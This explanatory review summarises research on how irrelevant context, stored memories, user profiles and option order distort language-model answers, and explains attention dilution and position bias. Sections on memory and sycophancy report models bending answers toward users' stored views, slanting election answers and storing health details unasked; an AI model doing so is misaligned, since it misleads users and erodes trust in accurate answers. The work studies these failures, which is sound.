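In the paper's example, a customer contacts phone support, and the assistant wrongly concludes early on that the customer's prepaid balance is zero. The customer corrects the assistant, but the mistaken reply remains in the context window, and a later reply again treats the balance as zero. Deleting the assistant's replies removes the mistake, but also the record that the assistant has already recommended a restart, so it recommends one again.

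Deleting the assistant's earlier turns can cause much worse damage than a repeated suggestion. In one test of tool use, the tool results appeared only in those turns, and every model scored 0% without them. A less drastic method raised accuracy from 15.8% to 64.4% on programming tasks that a user revealed in pieces. It rebuilt the request from the user's messages and kept only the earlier work that a second model judged correct. The researchers picked these tasks for their difficulty, so the average gain on ordinary programming tasks would probably be smaller.

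The second model was vulnerable to the same problem. When it saw the assistant's replies while working out what the user wanted, final accuracy on two of three tasks was lower than with no intervention.

To find out how often models rely too much on past replies, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 replies by GPT-5.2 from 150 conversations. Haiku flagged 104 replies (14.3%), and 39.3% of the conversations had at least one flagged reply. In the most common type of flagged reply, GPT-5.2 stuck to an earlier version of the task after the user had changed it. It also reused old code where it no longer belonged and repeated false claims.

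In one real conversation, a user asked for code to cluster data with a method called UMAP, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". When the old code was in its context, the model copied a UMAP setting for measuring distance into the t-SNE code, which introduced a bug. It wrote a correct program when the old code was left out.

The 14.3% is one model's estimate about another, and the researchers checked only some of the flagged replies by hand. When they replaced the past replies with unrelated text of the same length, the errors disappeared in every case they retested. This shows that length alone doesn't produce these errors. But the result was almost certain, because the replacements were random Wikipedia passages or, for the coding errors, random Python code, and no longer contained the mistakes the model had been copying. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if the researchers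 had regenerated the reply from the original history.

### Arguments and long reading

A model's past replies can mislead it within a single task. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether context also changes the positions models take more broadly. They asked models a set of questions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked the same questions again. They recorded both the opinions models stated, such as support for veganism, and the actions they chose that implied an opinion, such as picking a vegan restaurant.

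In the deliberate version, another model tried to change the first model's mind. The two either debated from opposite sides or held a ten-round conversation in which one tried to persuade the other. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, which one model had accepted and the other had refused. The table shows the percentage of positions that changed:

| Model | Stated, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated, after persuasion | Action, after persuasion |
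|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 24.4 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 37.8 | 25.0 |

A model's stated positions were a poor guide to its actions. GPT-5 changed its stated positions twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4 in the debates, but the two changed their actions equally often. Checking only Claude's stated positions would have underestimated the effect on its actions. Stated positions mostly changed in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

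Changing one's mind after an argument can be reasonable. In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) distinguish revision, a change of opinion caused by new evidence, from drift, a change caused by a chatbot's nudging. They apply the distinction to users' opinions, but it is just as useful for models. The persuasion figures in the table come from conversations in which the persuader relied on information. When the persuader appealed to the views of prominent people instead, GPT-5 still changed 64.4% of its stated positions. Across all five persuasion techniques, the rate ranged from 60.8% to 72.7%, so the quality of the evidence probably had little effect.

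In the other version, nobody tried to persuade the model. It read long texts by or about political and historical figures, or researched them on the web, and then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. These are the percentages that changed:

| Model | Stated, after reading | Stated, after research | Action, after reading | Action, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
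| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

Reading changed stated positions less than argument did, but the two versions used different questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The change may have been smaller because political opinions are harder to shift than answers to moral dilemmas.

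Some answers would have changed even if the researchers had asked twice with nothing in between. The research columns give a rough idea of how many. Only 1.7% of GPT-5's stated positions changed after research, so chance probably explains little of the 13.5% that changed after reading. The effect on actions is less clear because, in most models, actions changed about as often after research as after reading. This could mean that both activities influence actions equally or that much of the change is ordinary variation.

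Longer reading generally had more effect when the texts were conservative. With progressive texts, the shifts usually appeared early and didn't keep growing. Geng and colleagues examined only two texts of each kind in this comparison, so the difference may come from the particular books.

### What ChatGPT remembers

The effects described so far come from text within one conversation, so a user can avoid them by starting a new one. Stored memories, however, carry over into new conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 people who had requested their data under European privacy law and then donated it.

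Only 84 of the memories, or 4%, followed a user's request to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed a few requests phrased differently.

About 28% of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained something about the user's mental life, such as a goal, a belief or a feeling. One recorded that a user feared failure, especially in major career decisions. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of the participants, although OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't store sensitive details unless the user asks. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o assigned the categories, and it agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74% of the time.

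The user's own writing directly supported 84% of the memories, but an accurate memory can still be irrelevant. For example, a note about a user's fear of failure is a distraction when the user asks how to convert a recipe to metric units.

These memories came from a tool that saved notes during a conversation. OpenAI's newer background process may keep different things.

### A profile of the user and a question about Kevin

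Kevin has worked at the same company for a few years and unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion. Is he most likely to feel pride, relief, joy, hope or guilt? The answer key lists joy. The answer should not depend on who is asking, because the question is about Kevin.

In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models questions like this from a psychological test of emotional understanding. Each model answered first with no user profile, then with invented profiles in its memory. The researchers wrote 30 profiles in two versions, one with money and useful connections and one with hardship and few resources. Before testing the models, they dropped nine of the 42 questions because at least a fifth of human annotators thought the answer might reasonably depend on the user.

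Advantaged and disadvantaged profiles both changed accuracy significantly in 11 of the 15 models. Accuracy fell in ten and rose in GPT-OSS 20B, from 63.6% to about 70%. Llama 3.2 90B fell the most, from 84.8% to 64.9% with advantaged profiles and 62.2% with disadvantaged ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.9% to 80.1% and 77.4%, respectively.

The count of 11 makes the problem sound more uniform than it was. With 33 questions left, each question is worth about 3 points, and four of the ten models that got worse lost less than that. Phi-4-mini lost about half a point at most. Most of the baseline scores are exact multiples of one thirty-third, which is what a single run would produce. A lucky or unlucky baseline run could explain a difference of a question or two, but not easily a loss of 20 points.

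Six of the larger models did significantly better with advantaged profiles than with disadvantaged ones. The gap was 2.7 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.1 for DeepSeek-R1. Signs of class and other traits in a résumé or medical record have similar effects. But having any profile at all hurt Claude more than the type of profile did, since even the advantaged profiles lowered its score by 10.8 points.

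The researchers also read the reasoning behind wrong answers. Most models had drawn on the user's profile and often gave it too much weight. GPT-OSS was again the exception.

Fang and colleagues then trained two very small models on 500 examples of ignoring an irrelevant profile. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy with profiles rose from 53.3% to 63.7%, but its score for following instructions fell from 59.5% to 55.4%, perhaps because it also learned to ignore some parts of the prompt that it should obey.

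### Does memory make models more agreeable?

Sycophancy is models' tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Without memory, it usually begins with something the user writes in the current conversation. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that a system with memory can retrieve a user's old opinion and put it back in the context, so sycophancy can begin without the user repeating that opinion.

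Pulipaka and colleagues tested models on 200 factual or neutral questions, each accompanied by notes about the user's beliefs, identity or work. The median model failed on 97% of them, meaning a judge model found its answer clearly bent toward the user's views. On 53% of another 200 questions, the median model brought in notes from an unrelated part of the user's life. The researchers call this "cross-domain leakage", though only the user sees the information.

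The researchers used a search program that repeatedly altered the notes and questions and kept the combinations most likely to make models fail. They then checked the results on models that hadn't been used in the search. The results show that a suitable combination of note and question can make nearly every model sycophantic. They don't show how often this happens by accident, so a user shouldn't expect 97% of ordinary answers to be sycophantic.

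Later sycophancy also depends on what happened in the original conversation. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared conversations in which the assistant had gone along with a user's mistaken belief with ones in which it had pushed back. With a memory system called Zep, pushing back reduced later sycophancy from 24.8% to 15.7% on moral questions and from 8.5% to 3.6% on science questions. Sycophancy dropped sharply in all the systems tested when the user had admitted the mistake, a correction the systems were right to use.

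Personalising less isn't a complete solution. Myakala and colleagues tested seven older models and found that those that adapted most to the user resisted drift poorly, while the more factual ones missed users' genuine changes of mind.

### The same election questions with memory on and off

These experiments all used invented user profiles. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test on real accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, the project's researchers at Princeton recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, five states with competitive Senate races. The participants told the researchers their party and opinions, but the researchers didn't pass these on to ChatGPT, so it could learn a user's politics only from that person's past conversations.

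A browser extension sent the questions from each participant's own account, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Some questions were about facts, such as where the candidates stood on corruption, how tariffs had affected the country or what had happened at a Trump rally. Others asked for advice, as when one user who cared most about the cost of living asked whom to vote for in Texas.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received the four answers to each question together, in random order, and were not told which ones had used memory.

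The researchers asked twice with memory and twice without, which let them separate the effect of memory from chance. They took the average gap between an answer with memory and one without, and subtracted the average gap between two answers in the same setting. Suppose the two answers with memory score −1 and 0, and the two without it both score 1. The gaps between settings are 2, 2, 1 and 1, averaging 1.5. The gaps within settings are 1 and 0, averaging 0.5, so the effect of memory is 1 point.

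The actual effect was about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, or 0.12 standard deviations. It was statistically significant (p < 0.001) and largest for questions about the news. Answers also moved toward the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, which is equivalent to a one-point shift in roughly one answer out of twelve, but the evidence for this shift is weaker (p < 0.05).

The judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources, and suggest that the slant came from what the answers emphasised. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, a short item for the journalism site Nieman Lab, quotes two smaller differences: answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

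The project published two examples. Without memory, a Michigan Democrat whose main concern was protecting democracy got a neutral answer, rated 0. With memory, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. For an Ohio Republican concerned about prescription drug costs, the rating was −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. Neither example is typical, and the Michigan shift is about 30 times the average effect.

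The Ohio example also shows a problem with the researchers' summary that personalised answers "contain more partisan slant". Memory moved that answer toward the user's party, but the move made it neutral. The main measure counts any difference between the answers with and without memory, including a move toward the middle, so it shows that memory changes the slant but not that memory increases it.

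Some of the influence may be legitimate. A person who asks whom to vote for wants advice that fits their priorities, and past conversations may reveal what those are. But a person's priorities shouldn't change the answer to a question about what happened at a rally, and memory had the most effect on news questions.

The results are preliminary, and the researchers plan further experiments. Even with memory off, as in the baseline, ChatGPT often has access to a user's full name and general location, so the audit measures what memory adds to those details, not the full effect of knowing who is asking.

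## Does the order of the same information change the verdict?

Models often change their choice when two options trade places, especially when the options are close in quality. The favoured position varies with the model and even with the layout of the prompt. Unlike a chatbot's memory or a stray review, order can't be removed from the prompt, because one of two résumés has to come first. Researchers therefore have no order-free baseline and compare one order with another instead.

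The position of a fact in a long text and the position of an option in a list cause different problems. A model may fail to use a cancellation clause on page 30 of a 60-page hotel contract, and moving the clause may help. But if Hotel A has an advantage because it is listed first, moving Hotel B to the top only gives Hotel B the advantage instead.

### Facts in the middle of a long text

According to *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), the experiment in *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) gave models a question and a set of documents, and changed the position of the document that contained the answer. Accuracy was high when that document came near the beginning or the end and much lower when it came in the middle. The drops were severe for GPT-3.5 and the Claude model of the time.

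Some open models still show this dip. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) found it in three sizes of Qwen3. In Hunyuan-A13B, *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that retrieval was weakest for facts 30 to 80% of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. More training on long texts made the dip smaller. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) trained six open models to rely less on position, and accuracy rose at every middle position tested. The largest gain for Vicuna-7B, an old model, was 18 points. Another paper with the short title *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the dip to the mix of tasks that models learn from.

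Instructions don't seem to follow the same U-shaped curve. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gave models lists of up to ten instructions and found that they generally followed the middle ones as often as the first and last. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) placed rules at five positions in the files that guide coding assistants and detected no U-shape, though the test could have missed a small one.

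It is unclear how much worse the strongest commercial models do with information in the middle of a long text. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin point out in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) that strong models now get nearly full marks on simple tests that hide one fact in a long text. These tests therefore can't show much about whether facts in the middle are harder to find.

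### Comparing each pair twice

To find out whether the order of options matters, researchers use a swap test, in which a model compares the same two options in both orders. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs of essays this way:

| Result across the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same essay wins both times | 60 |
| The essay in second place wins both times | 30 |
| The essay in first place wins both times | 10 |

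In the remaining 40 of the 100 pairs, the judge chose the same position both times, so it picked a different essay after the two were swapped. Order decided these verdicts, which makes the reversal rate 40%. If one essay in such a pair is better, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, and we can count that error without knowing which essay is better.

The reversal rate differs from the tilt toward one place. Second place won 120 of the 200 verdicts, or 60%. If the 40 reversals had been split evenly between first and second place, each place would have won 100 verdicts. There would have been no tilt, but order would still have decided 40 pairs.

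As with flip rates, some reversals happen by chance. A judge that chose at random would pick the same position in both orders on half the pairs, so a swap test also needs repeated runs in the same order.

### Four judges and 1,200 pairs of summaries

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. Four models each summarised every article, which gave 1,200 pairs of summaries. The researchers first made the summaries about equally long, because the longer one had been winning 74% of the time. Four judges then compared each pair in both orders and chose the better summary. The article came before the two summaries in one layout and after them in the other.

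The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the same place twice:

| Judge | Article first: first summary | Article first: second summary | Article last: first summary | Article last: second summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

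The total reversal rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b with the article last to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first. Nearly all of DeepSeek's reversals favoured the first summary.

Moving the article changed which place the judges favoured. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, they favoured the summary next to the article, so describing a model as biased toward first or second place can be misleading. Other tests have found that particular models strongly prefer one place. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that most early judges favoured first place. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting results on 908 pairs of summaries, choosing whichever summary came second both times on 794 of them and whichever came first both times on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no preference for either place.

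Zarei and colleagues also repeated identical prompts, with the article last. GPT-4o-mini changed its choice only 1.6% of the time and DeepSeek 4.1%, so chance explains little of their reversals. GPT-5-mini changed 12.8% of its choices, far below its reversal rate of 49%. GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9%. Swapping the summaries would produce about that many reversals even if order had no effect on the model, so chance may account for most of its 24% reversal rate.

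### Letting the judge call a tie

Letting the judges answer "equal" made them less consistent across the two orders in six of the eight combinations. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's reversals fell from 27% to 13% of pairs, but on another 26% it now answered "equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. DeepSeek's reversals rose from 53% to 70% even though it almost never answered "equal", so merely mentioning the option affected its choices.

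The researchers got better results when the judge first wrote a separate assessment of each summary, then used the two assessments to compare the summaries on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. When the judge could also answer "equal", the share of inconsistent results fell by 44 to 65%, to between 11% and 36%.

That reduction is relative to judging on the same four criteria without either remedy, which was often less consistent than just asking which summary was better. With the article first, GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency was 28% under the simple question and 36% with both remedies. The other seven combinations improved on the simple question, though one overall verdict and four separate ones aren't strictly comparable.

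Much of the consistency also came from the judges declining to choose. With both remedies, they answered "equal" in both orders 51 to 67% of the time and named the same winner in both only 9 to 29% of the time. "Equal" may be the right answer for two very similar summaries, but it doesn't help someone who has to pick one.

### Long lists and job candidates

The effect can grow as the list gets longer. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that older judge models were less consistent with three or four answers than with two. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) gave models questions with 5 to 160 options, only one of them correct. Accuracy fell on every task as the list grew, and a strong commercial model also got worse.

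More options make a question harder in any order, so the fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show a position effect. The researchers therefore kept the wrong options fixed and inserted the right one at different places. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right option less often the later it appeared in the list, and this disadvantage increased with the number of options. The researchers also recorded which wrong option the model preferred before they inserted the right one. The right option was less likely to replace that wrong option as the model's choice when it was near the end of the list.

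The longer prompt caused at most a small part of the problem. With 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text and no extra options, Llama's accuracy rose by 1.5 points on general questions and fell by 8.5 points on medical ones. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, lost at most 4.5 points with any amount of added text.

In shorter lists of job candidates, last place can be the best position. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four open models pairs of résumés in which one candidate had more of the qualifications for the job. All four chose the stronger candidate more often when that résumé came second. When it came first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger candidate less than half the time. Because the models could also declare a tie, this doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the weaker candidate was then more likely to win. With four résumés, the strongest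 candidate did best in last place and progressively worse closer to the top.

Newer commercial models showed a much smaller effect, in the opposite direction. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rank sets of four people for jobs, loans or emergency care. Being listed first improved a person's rank by 0.11 places on average, equivalent to moving up one place in about one of every nine rankings. This was about twice the largest effect of race in the same rankings, though the difference could be due to chance. When all four applications were identical except for a name or a hobby, the models always declared a tie.

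These experiments used different models, tasks and instructions, so they can't show whether commercial models are generally less sensitive to order. But given the results, an employer can't assume that a tool favours the top or the bottom of the list without testing it.

### When the options are nearly equal

Simple arithmetic explains why order matters most in close comparisons. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores each verdict from +2 (the option in first place is much better) to −2 (the option in second place is much better). It then splits the score into q, the judge's preference for option A, and b, its preference for whatever comes first:

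A first: v₁ = q + b

A second: v₂ = −q + b

Suppose b is 0.5. If the judge strongly prefers A, with q at 1.2, the scores are +1.7 and −0.7, so A wins in both orders. If q is only 0.2, the scores are +0.7 and +0.3, and whichever option comes first wins. The preference for first place is the same in both cases, but it decides the result only when it is larger than the preference for A.

Most of the evidence fits the explanation that order matters more when the options are close in quality. Zarei and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of judges which found a stronger position bias when the gap in quality was smaller. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) used sets of job candidates designed so that a model should choose the target candidate half the time. Depending on the order, GPT-4 often chose that candidate almost every time or almost never. In the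 summary experiment, however, the pairs whose verdicts reversed were hardly more alike in wording than the other pairs. Two summaries can use similar words and still differ in quality, so this is weak evidence against the explanation. The results with stronger and weaker résumés are a better reason for caution, because they show that order can also matter when one option is clearly better.

When order decides between two equally good candidates, whether the result is fair depends on how the list was arranged. A random order works as a lottery between equals, which many people would accept as fair. An alphabetical list favors the same people every time, and a seller who can influence the order of a product list can put their own product in the favored position.

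Keeping the same order in every pair also distorts totals. In the example with 100 pairs of essays, suppose each pair has one essay from each of two schools, and each school won 30 of the 60 consistent pairs. If one school's essays always came second, that school would win those 30 pairs plus the 30 in which the judge always picked the second essay, for a total of 60. If its essays always came first, it would win only 40. A reader who saw just one of these totals would conclude that one school taught writing better, although the consistent verdicts were evenly split.

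### What the remedies cost

Judging each pair in both orders takes twice as many model calls. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes the usual rule, which records a tie if the two verdicts conflict. The rule prevents a fixed order from giving one side an advantage, but it would leave 40 of the 100 essay pairs undecided. An employer with one vacancy would still need a person or another rule to choose.

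Showing each pair in a random order spreads the advantage of position evenly without requiring two verdicts on every pair. Suppose a judge chooses résumé A 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. If the order is random, the judge chooses A 60% of the time, the average of the two rates. Over 1,000 such pairs, the résumé the judge prefers would win about 600 times.

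But A still loses any single random-order comparison 40% of the time. Asking once in each order doesn't settle the matter either. If the two verdicts are independent, the judge will choose A twice with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% and B twice with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, and will contradict itself the remaining 56% of the time. Taking the majority of many random-order verdicts helps slowly:

| Number of verdicts | Chance that A wins the majority |
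|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

Real comparisons are often less close than this. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6% of a pair's verdicts went against its majority, but for the least stable pair the figure was 56% (ties counted as a third verdict). It took 11 verdicts on average to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. Even the majority verdict shows only the judge's usual preference, which may be wrong.

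Averaging works better for scoring many items than for settling one comparison. In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) scored student essays from 5,000 sampled comparisons. Reversing the order changed 10 to 17% of GPT-4o's judgments and 43 to 51% of those by Mistral 7B, a much weaker model. Yet judging every pair in both orders raised agreement with human markers by at most 0.026, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and slightly lowered it for GPT-4o-mini. The essays in each pair were already in random order, so many of the errors probably cancelled out without a second verdict.

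Trying every order soon becomes impractical as lists get longer. Four candidates can appear in 24 orders and ten in more than 3.6 million, so a developer has to test a sample. Lin and colleagues combined the results from several shuffled lists, which raised Llama's accuracy by about 20 points with 160 options. Splitting the list into small groups and comparing the winners helped about as much. Both methods require more computation than a single pass.

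When the model scores each option separately, no option comes before another in the prompt. However, the model must reread the job description for every candidate, and Du and Liu (2026) argue in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* that it also can't compare the candidates. In the essay experiment, GPT-4o's separate scores agreed less with human marks than its comparisons did (0.51 against 0.65 on one set of school essays). The comparison method also trained a small scoring model on the results, so comparing the essays may not account for the whole difference.

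In the hiring experiment, Roy and colleagues found that separate scores from 0 to 100 reflected missing qualifications more reliably than yes-or-no decisions did. For one software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time when asked for a yes or no. However, the cut-off score that best matched the yes-or-no decisions differed between models, at 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two. A candidate scoring 60 would pass with the first two models and fail with the others, so an employer who changed models would have to reset the cut-off.

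## Why do models fail to ignore what they should ignore?

Models fail to ignore irrelevant information partly because their design gives every available token some weight in the calculation. But this doesn't explain why a model follows one irrelevant passage and disregards another, which probably depends on what it learned in training. The best evidence for any explanation comes from experiments in which researchers change the suspected cause and the errors change too. Correlations are weaker evidence, and some common explanations are still conjecture.

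### How attention works

In each layer, a model updates the list of numbers for each token with information from other tokens, a process called attention. To update a token, the model computes a score for every token it can draw on, with higher scores for better matches. It then turns the scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ into weights with a function called softmax:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

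Finally, the attention head adds up the information from all the tokens, each multiplied by its weight. The weights sum to 1. Softmax can give an irrelevant token a tiny weight but not exactly zero, because e raised to any power is positive.

Many tiny weights can add up to a large one. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 and n irrelevant tokens score 0. Since e⁰ is 1, the relevant token's weight is

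e⁵ / (e⁵ + n)

With 100 irrelevant tokens, the relevant token's attention weight is about 0.60. With 10,000, it is about 0.015, even though the token's score is the same. Researchers call this dilution. To keep its weight at 0.60 among 10,000 irrelevant tokens, the relevant token would need a score of about 9.6. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the gap between relevant and irrelevant scores has to grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and proposes replacing softmax with a function that can give a weight of exactly zero.

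Irrelevant text does more damage when it resembles the relevant material. A token that scores 3 has as much weight as 20 tokens that score 0, so seven or eight tokens that score 3 would together match the weight of the relevant token. This fits the earlier finding that a small share of misleading passages causes most of the harm.

The example is simplified. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and every head calculates its own scores. One head may give the relevant token little weight while another gives it a lot. Models can also learn to widen the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant tokens. And a token with a small weight can still determine the answer if the information from the other tokens mostly cancels out.

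### Finding one document among 10,000

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in a small model trained to pick out the document that answers a question. On a set of web search questions, the model chose correctly 95.8% of the time from 500 documents and 0.2% of the time from 10,000 (about a million tokens). In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total output shrank by only about a third, so information from the wrong documents had replaced information from the right one.

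To test whether dilution caused the errors, the researchers multiplied the attention scores by a factor that grows with the number of documents. With 10,000 documents, this raised accuracy from 0.2% to about 17%. Restricting the later layers to the 256 most promising documents raised it to 18.8%.

Both results are still far below 95.8%, but most of that fall seems to come from the larger collection containing more plausible wrong documents. A conventional search model, which scores each document separately and so can't suffer from dilution, also fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. The effect of dilution is clearer on another set of questions, where the conventional model still found the right document 79.5% of the time in a collection of 10,000. The unmodified language model found it 0.5% of the time. Sharpening the scores raised this to 56.8%, and restricting the documents raised it to 78.5%.

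This is good intervention evidence, but only for small models searching collections far larger than those they were trained on. The researchers also report that the commercial model Gemini-3-flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the web search questions. That drop is close to the conventional model's, so it provides little evidence about dilution.

Dilution also can't explain why length alone hurts accuracy. When Du and colleagues masked the filler so that it got no attention weight, their models still made more errors. The researchers suspect that training leaves models with a bias about where information appears.

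### Why earlier tokens have an advantage

Models that generate text use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the mask favours early tokens, and that this bias grows with every layer.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and any earlier tokens. After one layer, the second token is already half made up of the first. In the next layer, the third token takes in the first one directly and also through the second. The table shows where the third token's information comes from:

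| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Wu and colleagues prove that, with enough layers, nearly all the information a model uses comes from the first token, whatever the text is about. Positional encodings, which represent how far apart tokens are, partly counter this by favouring nearby tokens within each layer.

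Their proof covers a simplified, attention-only network with one head per layer, and in real models influence doesn't collapse onto the first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds residual connections, which carry each token's existing numbers forward from layer to layer. The theory then predicts that influence spreads more broadly, often in a U-shape that favours the beginning and end of the text. This resembles the dip in accuracy for facts in the middle of a long document.

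Some evidence also comes from intervening on the model. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) changed the causal mask in a model's earlier layers and found that attention in later layers changed as well. But the mask can't fully explain position effects, because models with the same basic design favour different positions when they compare two options.

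### Words that carry over from the context

Some attention heads make words in the context more likely to appear in the answer, even when those words have nothing to do with the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this effect contextual entrainment. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, they put a sentence or a single random word before a factual question. When the word was "Promotion", for example, models gave it a higher probability as the colour of a mango's flesh. Such words usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and appearing in the context could multiply that probability by 10 to 100.

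They then searched for the heads responsible and, in Llama-3.1-8B, found 36 out of 1,024 for questions about capital cities. When the context mentioned another country's capital, that city rose on average from about 1,757th to 38th among the model's possible next tokens. With the 36 heads switched off, it rose only to about 1,290th. The right capital ranked first on average in every case, so the effect probably matters most when a wrong answer is already almost as likely as the right one.

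Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences across 26 models and showed that it can cause errors. They put a true but irrelevant statement, such as "Paris is part of France", before a question such as which country Tokyo is in. This lowered the accuracy of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B from 84.8% to 75.6%. Switching off a small set of attention heads, 2 to 4% of those in each model they tested, raised it to 81.0%. Switching off the same number of random heads didn't help.

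Larger models were generally less likely to repeat a sentence from the context, but the context made them more likely to produce other statements on similar topics. Its subject matter may therefore influence them more, which could be one reason why larger models aren't always harder to distract, though the evidence is only a correlation with size.

### Why close decisions flip first

Wang and colleagues measured how far irrelevant text pushes the answers of image-reading models. They used the margin, which is the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers:

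m = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

A margin of 0 means the two answers are equally likely. At a margin of 2, "yes" is about 7.4 times as likely as "no".

If m₀ is the margin without irrelevant text, the margin with it is roughly a·m₀ + b. The researchers call this an affine margin shift. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, answering questions about whether an object is in a picture, they found

margin with the text ≈ 0.55 × m₀ − 1.05

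The 0.55 makes the model less sure of every answer, and the −1.05 pushes it toward "no". Counting only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", the formula gives these results:

| Margin without the text | Chance of "yes" without the text | Margin with the text | Chance of "yes" with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 1.15 | 76% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.05 | 51% |
| 1 | 73% | −0.50 | 38% |
| −1 | 27% | −1.60 | 17% |
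| −4 | 2% | −3.25 | 4% |

A "yes" stays a "yes" only if its original margin is above 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9, which is a probability of 87%. Answers that start as "no" don't flip. In the tests, flips were also most common when the original margin was small. The shift was predictable enough that reversing the formula on new questions reduced the flip rate from 16.6% to 6.1%.

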